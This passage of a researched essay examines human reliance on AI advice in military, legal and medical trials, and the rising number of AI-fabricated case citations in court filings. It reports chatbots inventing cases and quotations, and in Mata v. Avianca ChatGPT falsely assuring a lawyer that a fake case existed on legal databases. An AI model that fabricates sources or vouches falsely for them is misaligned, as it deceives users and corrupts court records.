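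The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make under-reliance far more common than over-reliance. That figure is probably too high. The totals behind it, 1,592 rounds for civilians and 516 for cadets, are about as large as they would be if they included every easier round with AI advice. In roughly half of those rounds, the advice would have matched the participant's first answer. The 45% therefore seems to include rounds in which participants were already right and kept their answer after receiving matching advice.

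*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a larger military study, also reports aversion. It used a close replica of a decision-support system from real military targeting. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The gap was widest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

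The result is evidence against the assumption that soldiers will defer to a machine because it is a machine, but it does not show that they rely on it too little. Suppose officers approve 70% of recommendations from human analysts and 60% of those from the system, when only half of each deserve approval. The officers would be more averse to the system than to the analysts, but they would still approve too many of its targets. Closing the gap by providing more detail would likewise be an improvement only if the extra approvals were correct. In the experiments with the fictional model Theta, explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers.

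An Australian experiment in 2024 tested 81 trainee officers on decisions that had right and wrong answers (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each trainee watched 12 short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops and decided whether to shoot, under orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some films carried correct labels like those of an AI object detector, some carried incorrect labels and some had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether trainees made the right decision.

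Trainees made many errors that correct labels could have prevented. If the published coefficients come from an ordinary logit model, trainees who saw the sharper footage of one scene were right about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the stranger had a camera, because they usually shot. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a useful effect of the labels. The researchers had also warned that labels could be wrong, which may have led trainees to ignore them. But Holbrook's robot gave a similar warning, and people still followed its advice.

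The difference may have arisen because the Australian trainees were watching the stranger as they decided, while Holbrook's participants were trying to recall a symbol that had disappeared. People seem to rely on a machine more when their own evidence is poor. A targeting officer may be more like Holbrook's participants when a system bases its recommendation on thousands of records the officer hasn't read.

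Soldiers' own accounts of their reliance are less useful. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical advice in military decisions, participants often doubted a machine's moral understanding, and none described following it blindly. But the pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message had also said such a message was not enough to justify a shutdown.

### Stakes and repetition

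Participants' decisions in these experiments could not kill anyone or lead to an inquiry. Real stakes might make people more careful. Holbrook's participants showed signs of this by holding on to "civilian" judgements, as did the Israeli personnel, who were warier of the system when more bystanders would die. Stress and fatigue could have the opposite effect, and neither experiment reproduced them. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military procedures for detecting threats.

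The experiments also consist of a dozen or so separate decisions, whereas an officer who uses one system for months can learn where it fails, but may also stop looking for errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An experiment in which half the advice is wrong could therefore understate reliance on a good system. The aircraft task can't measure omission errors, and it doesn't cover standing orders. If a headquarters instructs its staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, an individual officer's good judgement may make little difference.

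Error rates per decision also don't account for the number of decisions. As an illustration, Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. If recommendations from both were equally likely to be wrong, and officers approved the AI's mistakes half as often as those from the human-led process, they would still approve about 90 times as many AI mistakes over the year.

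## Trials with lawyers and doctors using AI

Several trials have given AI tools to people trained for the task, including law students near the end of their studies, physicians and pathologists. Most of the tools produced prose, but some gave doctors only a number or a category. These trials are better evidence of what professionals gain from AI than online experiments are. Some also measured what happens when the AI is wrong.

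### Law students with two kinds of AI

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of AI help with legal analysis. Law students worked much faster with GPT-4, but their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues tested two newer tools. One was o1-preview, a "reasoning model" from OpenAI that works through a problem before answering. The other was Vincent AI, a legal research tool from vLex. Vincent uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it searches a database of legal sources and bases its answer on what it finds.

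Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, describes the design. The 127 students completed six tasks, such as writing to a client, analysing a complaint and drafting a contract. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, in random combinations. The researchers then graded the work for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism. The main results, as reported by LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) and vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025), were:

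| | No AI | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, on four of the six tasks | – | 10% to 28% | 8% to 15% |
| Time saved, on five of the six tasks | – | 12% to 28% | 14% to 37% |
| Hallucinations in all finished work | 4 | 11 | 3 |

Both tools made the students' work clearer, better organised and more professional. The o1-preview model also deepened the legal analysis in three tasks. The evidence on accuracy was mixed. The only clear gain came when students used o1-preview on a task about a single document they already had.

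The hallucination counts are small. If every student finished every task, each column covers 254 pieces of work, so even with o1-preview there was only about one hallucination per 23 pieces. If the true rates with o1-preview and without AI were equal, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would occur about 12% of the time. The difference between three hallucinations with Vincent and four without AI is too small to support vLex's claim, in a press release, that Vincent hallucinates less than humans. OpenAI and vLex let the students use their tools for free, but Schwarcz and colleagues report that neither company funded the trial.

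The counts also cover only the errors that remained in finished work, so they don't show how many the tools produced or how many the students caught. A grade may not reflect how serious an error would be in practice. A memo could earn a higher mark for its clarity and analysis even though it contains an invented case that would bring a sanction if a lawyer filed it.

A more recent trial tested whether AI leaves students with a weaker grasp of the law. The researchers were Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. About 100 students took part, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. They summarised the rules in a set of legal materials, answered multiple-choice questions, wrote a memo applying the rules to new facts and then revised it. Half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for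 the summary and were told to check its output against the materials. Nobody had AI for the questions or the first draft of the memo.

The AI group wrote better memos, although the researchers had expected worse ones. In an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz said that the advantage disappeared once they controlled for the quality of the summaries. He concludes that AI had helped the students understand the rules, and that they kept this understanding after losing access to AI. The trial lasted three hours, so it can't show how years of such help would affect a lawyer's skills.

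Everyone used AI for the final revision. Weak memos improved, but strong ones got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with only 20 minutes left overlooked small changes in wording that made their text less precise. Chance may explain part of the decline, because a memo's first score depends partly on luck and the highest-scoring memos would tend to score lower the second time anyway. No group revised without AI for comparison.

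### How accurate legal research tools are

Few published studies measure how often legal research tools are right. According to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, an early Stanford study found that general-purpose chatbots hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries. *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh and Surani, 2025) then tested the leading RAG tools of 2024 and found that they hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* still cited that range in June 2026.

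LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) explains that hallucinations include invented cases and real cases that a tool mischaracterises or that do not apply. Mischaracterised cases take longer to catch, because a lawyer has to read a case to find out whether it supports her argument.

In *VLAIR* (2025), Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, put 200 questions about American law to practising lawyers, ChatGPT and three legal research tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). The researchers collected the AI answers in July 2025. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any resource except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Half of the overall score was for accuracy, 40% for citing the right sources and 10% for presentation.

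The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the legal tools scored 78% to 81% and ChatGPT scored 80%. The lawyers scored 71%, according to a vendor's press release on Business Wire. The legal tools had a clearer advantage over ChatGPT on sources, averaging six points more.

For the Vals accuracy scores, graders gave three points for a correct answer, two for one with minor faults, one for one with serious faults and none for a wrong or missing answer. A tool would score 80% if four-fifths of its answers were correct and the rest wrong or missing, or if two-fifths were correct and three-fifths had minor faults. The scores therefore can't show whether hallucinations have become rarer since 2024.

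The comparison with lawyers also needs care because the lawyers gave shorter answers, which lost marks when they left out details in the reference answer. However, the lawyers had fewer scores of zero than the AI products. On a question about whether the Federal Trade Commission regulates nonprofit organisations, they scored 18% because they omitted the exceptions, while every AI product scored at least 80%. On a question about a "sponsor" selling through an unlicensed broker, the lawyers recognised that the question was about securities and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80% because they took it to be about real estate or missed the right provisions.

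Some of the published figures are inconsistent. According to the report, the AI products outscored the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and the lawyers led by an average of nine points where they did better. Those figures imply an overall lead for AI of at least 21 points, but the overall scores, which are safer to rely on, differ by only five to nine.

Participating companies could also withdraw their products before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor did not want its results made public. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. If vendors withdraw when they do badly, the published scores will be better than the overall market's. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

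The market leaders' tools have changed since 2024, so LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with the old figures. It also reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. One brief does not establish an error rate, so a firm that wants a current rate for its own tool and kind of question will probably have to measure it.

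### Doctors who received wrong advice

Trained people can also get too little from a good system. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some physicians a chatbot alongside their usual resources and others only those resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, the median score was 76% for those with the chatbot and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians may have rejected good advice, but they may also have prompted the chatbot less skilfully than the researchers who tested it alone.

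A 2025 trial in Pakistan tested the opposite error by planting mistakes in a chatbot's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians had access to unaltered advice, and for the other half the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases.

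Physicians scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the partly flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

These averages include three cases on which both groups had sound advice. If the errors had no effect on those cases, scores on the other three must have fallen by about 28 points to produce the 14-point average fall. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the flawed advice affected only those participants, their scores on the flawed cases fell by about 28 ÷ 0.7 = 40 points. This rough estimate suggests how much an overall average can understate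 the effect of a wrong answer on someone who reads it.

The trial had no group without AI. Physicians given flawed advice were misled by it, but they also missed the correct advice that was helping the other group, so the harm compared with having no chatbot is probably smaller than 40 points.

More experienced doctors also follow wrong advice, though less often. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were rating categories, not prose. The first ten were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. As in the Pakistan trial, the system was wrong far more often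 than a hospital would accept, but doctors who see errors less often may be even less prepared for them.

Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors whose patients had used a chatbot before the consultation with those of doctors whose patients had not. A computer classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But the trial did not plant errors, so it can't show how the doctors would have handled bad advice.

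### Pathologists, anchoring and time pressure

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) compared the same specialists' work with and without AI, which the Pakistan trial did not do. It tested 28 specialists, 25 of them pathologists, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. Each specialist estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with the same images and an AI system's estimates. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

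The AI brought the specialists' estimates closer to the true percentage on average:

| Average error, in percentage points | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| Ten-second countdown | 15.3 | 12.2 |

A second measure gave a less favourable result. Direct DNA sequencing requires a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of that line. In 67 of the 560 assessments made with AI, the specialist switched to the AI's side of the line. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Estimates can become more accurate on average while more of them end up on the wrong side of the line. If the true figure is 23%, moving an estimate from 5% to 15% removes ten points of error but changes no decision, while moving one from 24% to 27% adds only three points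 of error but makes the sample look suitable when it is not.

Rosbach and colleagues report an automation-bias rate of 7%, or 38 of all 560 assessments. The rate must be higher among the assessments where the AI was on the wrong side of the cutoff. But some specialists might have changed their answers on a second look even without AI, and the study didn't measure how often that happens because no group repeated the task unaided.

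Most of the AI's influence was more gradual than a switch from one answer to another. Anchoring is the tendency to keep a judgement close to a figure one has already seen. The researchers modelled the final estimate as roughly a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI estimate

The weight w on the AI's estimate was about 0.44. At that weight, a pathologist who would have said 20% on her own but sees an AI estimate of 40% would settle on 0.56 × 20 + 0.44 × 40, or about 29%. She has not accepted the AI's figure and may feel she has used her own judgement, but her answer has crossed the 25% line.

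Giving the AI nearly half the weight is reasonable if its estimates are about as accurate as the pathologist's and its errors are independent of hers. But the specialists also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was less accurate than their own, though less strongly.

The countdown raised the weight on the AI's estimate from 0.41 to 0.48. Each condition had 19 harmful switches, but the average error in those cases rose from 19.4 to 27.8 points under the countdown. With so few cases, this is only suggestive. A countdown on each image also differs from the usual pressure in a laboratory, which comes from the number of specimens waiting.

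More experienced specialists relied on the AI less. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), the study's statistical model predicts a score 0.18 lower for someone with over 15 years' experience than for someone with under five. Rosbach and colleagues point out that this independence could also lead experts to reject accurate advice.

### When a higher average hides serious harm

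A trial can find a benefit on average and serious harm on the cases where the tool is wrong, because the cases where it is right are usually much more common. Suppose a tool adds 10 percentage points of accuracy on the 95% of cases it gets right and costs 40 points on the other 5%. The net gain is

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 9.5 − 2 = 7.5 points.

If staff without the tool are right 80% of the time on both kinds of case, they make 2,000 errors in 10,000 cases. With the tool, they avoid 950 of those errors and make 200 new ones, leaving 1,250. If a trial reported only the average, readers would see a clear success and would not learn that accuracy fell from 80% to 40% on 500 of the cases.

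A larger share of wrong answers can reverse the result. If users gain g when the tool is right and lose h when it is wrong, the average effect is zero at an error rate of g ÷ (g + h). In the example, that is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. A similar calculation applies to a study that McKnight's Senior Living reported, in which clinicians were 73.0% accurate unaided. Predictions from a standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points, and predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3. If a hospital's system behaved like the biased model on more than about 20% of cases and like the standard model on the rest, its clinicians would be more accurate without it.

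Some errors do more damage than others, so they should be weighed as well as counted. The tool in the example prevents 950 errors for every 200 it causes, so it does more harm than good if a new error does, on average, more than 4.75 times as much damage as a prevented one. That could happen in a hospital where most of the prevented errors would have meant a second appointment, but many of the new ones send patients home with an undiagnosed heart attack. The hospital should refuse the tool unless it can catch those errors in time or avoid using the tool on patients who may be having a heart attack.

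An institution should also refuse if it has no good reason to believe the error rate will stay well below the break-even point. A rate of 5% on last year's cases may not hold for new ones, especially if an opponent can learn what misleads the tool and produce more of it. An intelligence agency has more reason to worry about this than a firm using AI to summarise leases.

Which patients the tool harms also matters. If the 5% of cases are spread randomly, every patient has a better chance of a correct diagnosis with the tool. If they are all patients with the same rare condition, those patients' chance falls from 80% to 40% so that other patients' chance can improve. A hospital has a duty to each patient, and it does not meet that duty by improving the average for everyone else.

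Refusing to use the tool also leads to errors, an extra 750 in every 10,000 cases in the example, so an institution should first look for a way to keep the gain without the loss. If staff can recognise the kind of case that the tool gets wrong, they can handle those cases without it and keep the full 9.5-point gain. If they can't recognise those cases but can check every answer with little effort, as lawyers usually can with citations, they should use the tool and check every answer.

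## Fabricated citations in court filings

Courts keep receiving citations to cases that AI systems invented, even though a lawyer can usually check whether a case exists within a minute or two. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the best-known public list of court decisions about such material had 2,334 entries by 23 November 2026. Almost all of this evidence concerns prose, since the systems wrote briefs, case summaries and sometimes whole judgments.

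### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the case because Mata had missed the two-year time limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on claims against airlines. His lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit.

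Judge P. Kevin Castel's opinion on the lawyers' conduct in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) describes how one of them, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for legal research. Schwartz had about 30 years' experience, all in state courts. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". He first told it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, and it did so without citing any cases. He then asked it for supporting case law, specific holdings (the legal points that cases decided) and more cases. These requests presupposed that such cases existed, and ChatGPT invented some.

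Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing under penalty of perjury on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had read it for "flow" and grammar but had not looked at any of the cases it cited. He trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it, and neither man withdrew the filing. Castel could not find several of the cases either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. LoDuca filed what he said were copies or excerpts of eight. ChatGPT had written six of them, all for cases that did not exist.

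The fake opinions looked plausible at a glance. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* had a docket number and the names of three real federal judges. But the opinion began with a woman's claim over a man's death, switched to a different man's complaint that an airline had refused to let him board, and stopped without a conclusion. Another fake opinion cited itself as precedent. Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish" and thought anyone who read its opening passages would have seen that it made no sense.

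### Asking the chatbot whether its cases are real

Schwartz searched for *Varghese* and could not find it. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the leading legal databases. It is unclear when he asked. His first affidavit suggested the answer had reassured him before he filed. He later said he had asked only after Castel threatened sanctions in May, and that the answer confirmed his suspicions about ChatGPT. Castel treated the changing story as evidence of bad faith.

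Whenever he asked, the reply was almost worthless, because ChatGPT was likely to give it whether or not the case existed. Suppose a lawyer thinks a case is as likely to be invented as real, and that a chatbot vouches for 99% of real cases and 95% of the ones it has invented. After it vouches for this one, the chance that the case is real is

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.95) = 51%.

Now suppose she searches an independent database that holds 98% of real cases and no invented ones. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the case is real falls to 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 1), or about 2%.

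Schwartz's limited access made his failed search weaker evidence that the decision did not exist. But he testified that he knew of free websites where he could enter a citation and read the matching decision. The volume and page number that ChatGPT gave for *Varghese* belong to an unrelated case. Schwartz told the court he had thought the decision might be unpublished, under appeal or hard to access: "I just never thought it could be made up." Someone who completely rules out invention will learn nothing from a failed search, because any other explanation will seem more likely.

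Castel did not fully believe this account, because by April Schwartz knew that neither the other side nor the court had been able to find the cases. On 22 June 2023, Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty jointly on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge falsely named as an author of the fake opinions. He wrote that the record would look "quite different" if they had admitted what they had done in March or April.

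Checking whether each cited case existed would not have fixed all of the filing's problems. Castel notes in a footnote that only one of the real authorities fully supported the point it was cited for, and one other supported its point in part.

### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, started his list of court decisions on the problem in April 2025 because he could find little data on it. The list had 712 decisions at the end of that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 17 May 2026 it had 1,455. On 10 October it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to an analysis of the downloaded database by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

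Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a decision if the court discussed AI use in more than a passing remark and found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It makes some exceptions for cases in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. The database therefore leaves out false citations that nobody noticed, that a party withdrew before the judge wrote about them, or that the judge chose to ignore. It may also include a few human errors, because courts often infer AI use from the kind of mistake. A British list that counts suspected as well as confirmed cases had reached 100 by October 2026, according to Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

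An entry in Charlotin's list does not mean that the court punished anyone. Of the first 50 decisions in a January 2026 version, dated 9 to 23 January, 21 led to a warning and nine have no recorded outcome. In October, Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction.

The larger gap is that nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI, so the database can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain false citations. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of the 2026 civil lawsuits, other than debt collection, in two California counties. If use is anywhere near that common elsewhere, a few thousand decisions over more than three years is a small number. Charlotin told Robert much the same: "I don't think there are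 that many cases, all things considered."

### Who files them, and why

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn used the database to study 114 US cases, decided between June 2023 and early October 2025, in which lawyers' filings contained errors that AI had caused or probably caused. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. A tool was named in only 34 of the cases. Of those, 18 involved some version of ChatGPT and six involved Westlaw's AI tools, the next most common.

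These figures don't show that small firms make more mistakes with AI than large ones, or that ChatGPT is less accurate than its rivals. Small practices dominate the American legal profession, as Pfefferkorn notes, and ChatGPT may be the tool that lawyers use most. Large firms may also catch more errors before filing, although two with more than 1,000 lawyers appear in her data. By October 2026, Vaquill had counted 117 US lawyer entries that named a tool. About 57 involved ChatGPT or a related model, but between 30 and 40 involved a product sold to lawyers, so a firm that banned only ChatGPT could still file fabricated citations.

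Most US cases involve people representing themselves. Pfefferkorn counted 160 such cases, and a year later Vaquill counted 885, or 59% of the US total. Many of these people cannot afford a lawyer, so a free chatbot may be the only legal help they have. They are also less likely than a lawyer to know how to check a citation.

In a 404 Media article that Pfefferkorn summarises, lawyers caught filing fabricated citations blamed heavy caseloads, health problems and family duties, as well as co-counsel, junior lawyers and support staff whose work they could not trust. In many of her 114 cases, the lawyer had not understood that AI tools could give inaccurate results. Such a lawyer overestimates the chance that a citation is right, while an overloaded one has less time to check it. When two people share the work, as Schwartz and LoDuca did, each may also leave the checking to the other. These explanations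 deserve some caution because lawyers often give them to the judge who will decide their penalty.

In the New York appeal *LeTennier*, a lawyer filed 23 fake citations, many of them after someone had alerted him to the problem. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, he defended his work by telling the court that 90% of his citations were accurate. The court fined him $5,000 for the fabrications. A one-in-ten chance of error is a strong reason to check. With the illustrative figures used earlier, a $50 check would save an average of $980 per citation.

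### Real cases, misquoted or misdescribed

More recent decisions often concern real cases that do not contain the quoted words or support the lawyer's point. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the judge reviewed a government lawyer's brief and agreed with the plaintiff that it contained fabricated quotations and misrepresented court rulings. One of the misused decisions was a genuine appeals-court ruling, so checking only that the case existed would not have revealed the problem.

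There is still little evidence that errors are shifting from invented cases to misdescribed real ones. In Charlotin's January 2026 sample, 24 of the 50 entries list a false quotation or a misrepresented source, but 47 list at least one invented case. Castel had already found both kinds of error in 2023. A shift is plausible, though, because research tools that retrieve real cases make invented ones less likely and a simple look-up catches most of the rest, but neither protects much against misdescription.

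*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes mistakes ranging from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client. Subtler mistakes take longer to check, with the work growing from looking up a citation to searching a decision for a quotation to reading the whole case. Anyone who does not know the relevant area of law may miss a weak argument built on accurate sources.

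Suppose a brief relies on 30 cases. Confirming that they exist takes half an hour at a minute each, but reading them takes ten hours at 20 minutes each. If the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, reading a case costs $100. Suppose also that 2% of the brief's descriptions of cases are wrong and that reading catches 90% of those errors. If an uncaught error costs her $10,000, reading a case prevents an average loss of $180, which is more than the $100 it costs. If an uncaught error costs her only $3,000, reading prevents an average loss of $54, which is less than it costs.

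The lower figure may well be realistic for the lawyer. Castel cites a precedent that courts should not sanction lawyers for legal statements that are merely incorrect, and a misdescribed case can be mistaken for ordinary overstatement. But the client may lose the case because of the misdescription, and a judge may repeat it in a ruling. A lawyer who considers only her own losses will check too little, so courts have good reason to insist that she read the cases she cites. Vaquill quotes a federal appeals court as saying in *Park v. Kim* that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on.

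A lawyer can also appear to fix an error without correcting it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case from November 2026. After learning that quotations in his brief were fabricated, the lawyer removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

### Couvrette v. Wisnovsky

A similar correction contributed to the largest penalty for a US case in the database, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, which began as a family dispute over a winery. Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* reconstructs the case from the orders of the federal court in Oregon. Joanne Couvrette's side filed a brief in January 2025 that cited two invented cases, and another on 4 April that cited seven more. The defendants pointed out the two from January on the same day as the April filing. Four weeks later, her side filed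 a third brief with six more invented cases. The briefs also attributed eight invented quotations to real sources.

In late May her lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, filed amended briefs. They no longer cited the invented cases, but they still made the claims about the law that those cases had supposedly established. Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke called this an attempted "coverup". In December 2025 he dismissed Couvrette's claims permanently and fined Brigandi, and in March 2026 he set the legal fees that the lawyers had to repay:

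| Part of the penalty | Amount |
|---|---|
| 15 invented cases at $500 each | $7,500.00 |
| Eight invented quotations at $1,000 each | $8,000.00 |
| Defendants' legal fees | $94,704.38 |
| Total | $110,204.38 |

Clarke took the per-item penalties from *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC* (2025), which Oregon's Court of Appeals had decided nine days before his December order. He worried that fixed penalties would let lawyers treat fake citations as a business expense. A lawyer who saved $3,000 of research time and paid $2,500 in penalties for five invented cases would still come out $500 ahead. Having to pay the other side's legal fees as well makes the risk much less attractive.

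Brigandi owes about $96,000, and Timothy Murphy, the local lawyer who supported Brigandi's temporary admission to the Oregon court, owes the rest. Murphy did not write or sign the briefs, but Clarke penalised him for exercising no oversight. Clarke also found that Couvrette herself had probably used AI to draft the briefs. Brigandi says he never used AI, but a lawyer has to check a brief before signing it, whoever drafted it. By mid-June 2026 Brigandi had not paid the fine.

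Clarke called the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume", the ABA Journal reported. Most penalties are far smaller. Vaquill found a dollar figure in only 158 of the 587 US lawyer entries, and the median was $3,000. In Los Angeles, a judge ordered a lawyer for the insurer State Farm to pay $999.99. One more cent would have required a notice to the state bar, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*. Some courts have gone beyond fines. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended two immigration lawyers from practising before it for six months. They had not vetted citations from unlicensed brief writers, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations*. Another appeals court only reminded a lawyer to take care, over a dissent described in UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*.

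### Have sanctions deterred anyone?

When *Mata* became news, the programmer Simon Willison suspected the publicity would "inoculate" lawyers against similar mistakes. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), he called that assumption naive. Vaquill's count of US entries involving lawyers rose from four in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 (to 12 October).

That rise does not prove that sanctions failed. Lawyers were using AI much more, and judges and opponents had learned to look for its errors, so the count could have risen even if each lawyer had become more careful. Sanctions also take time to work. Clarke's first order came more than ten months after the first brief in *Couvrette*.

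The number of new cases may now be falling. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Part of this fall is probably due to delays in adding cases to the database. The other 944 decisions in the database date from before 2026, but it held only 712 at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin must have added about a quarter of the older decisions after that. Another 86 late additions to the third quarter would bring it level with the first.

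If the fall is real, it may understate the improvement. If the number of AI-assisted filings grew by half between the first and third quarters and courts remained equally alert, a drop from 462 cases to 376 would mean that detected errors per AI-assisted filing fell by 46%.

Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves can roughly separate the effect of better AI from that of sanctions. Better models help both groups, but only lawyers can lose a licence or a professional reputation. If the threat of sanctions had a strong effect, the lawyers' share of cases should have fallen. In Pfefferkorn's October 2025 data, lawyers accounted for 114 of 274 US cases, or 42%. Vaquill's count a year later included roughly 1,200 more cases, and lawyers accounted for about 473 of those, or 39%, which is at most a slight fall. The comparison gives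 little support for a large deterrent effect, but it can't rule out a modest one, because the two counts define lawyers' cases a little differently and AI use may have grown at different rates in the two groups.

Sanctions are unlikely to deter lawyers who do not know they are taking a risk, and until 2023 many lawyers probably shared Schwartz's belief that ChatGPT could not invent cases. Ignorance is a much weaker excuse now, but being caught does not always change a lawyer's behaviour. Five lawyers appear more than once in Pfefferkorn's sample, including one with four cases in 30 days, though some of their later filings may predate the first ruling.

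Courts may have more success deterring concealment. In 2026, two federal appeals courts said they probably would have, or might have, imposed lighter sanctions if the lawyers had been candid. That gives a lawyer who learns of a false citation a reason to admit it quickly, but it doesn't ensure that she will check the replacement. *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (Masnick, June 2026) describes lawyers for an American campaign group whose corrected brief contained more fake cases.

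## Law firms and judges whose own checks failed

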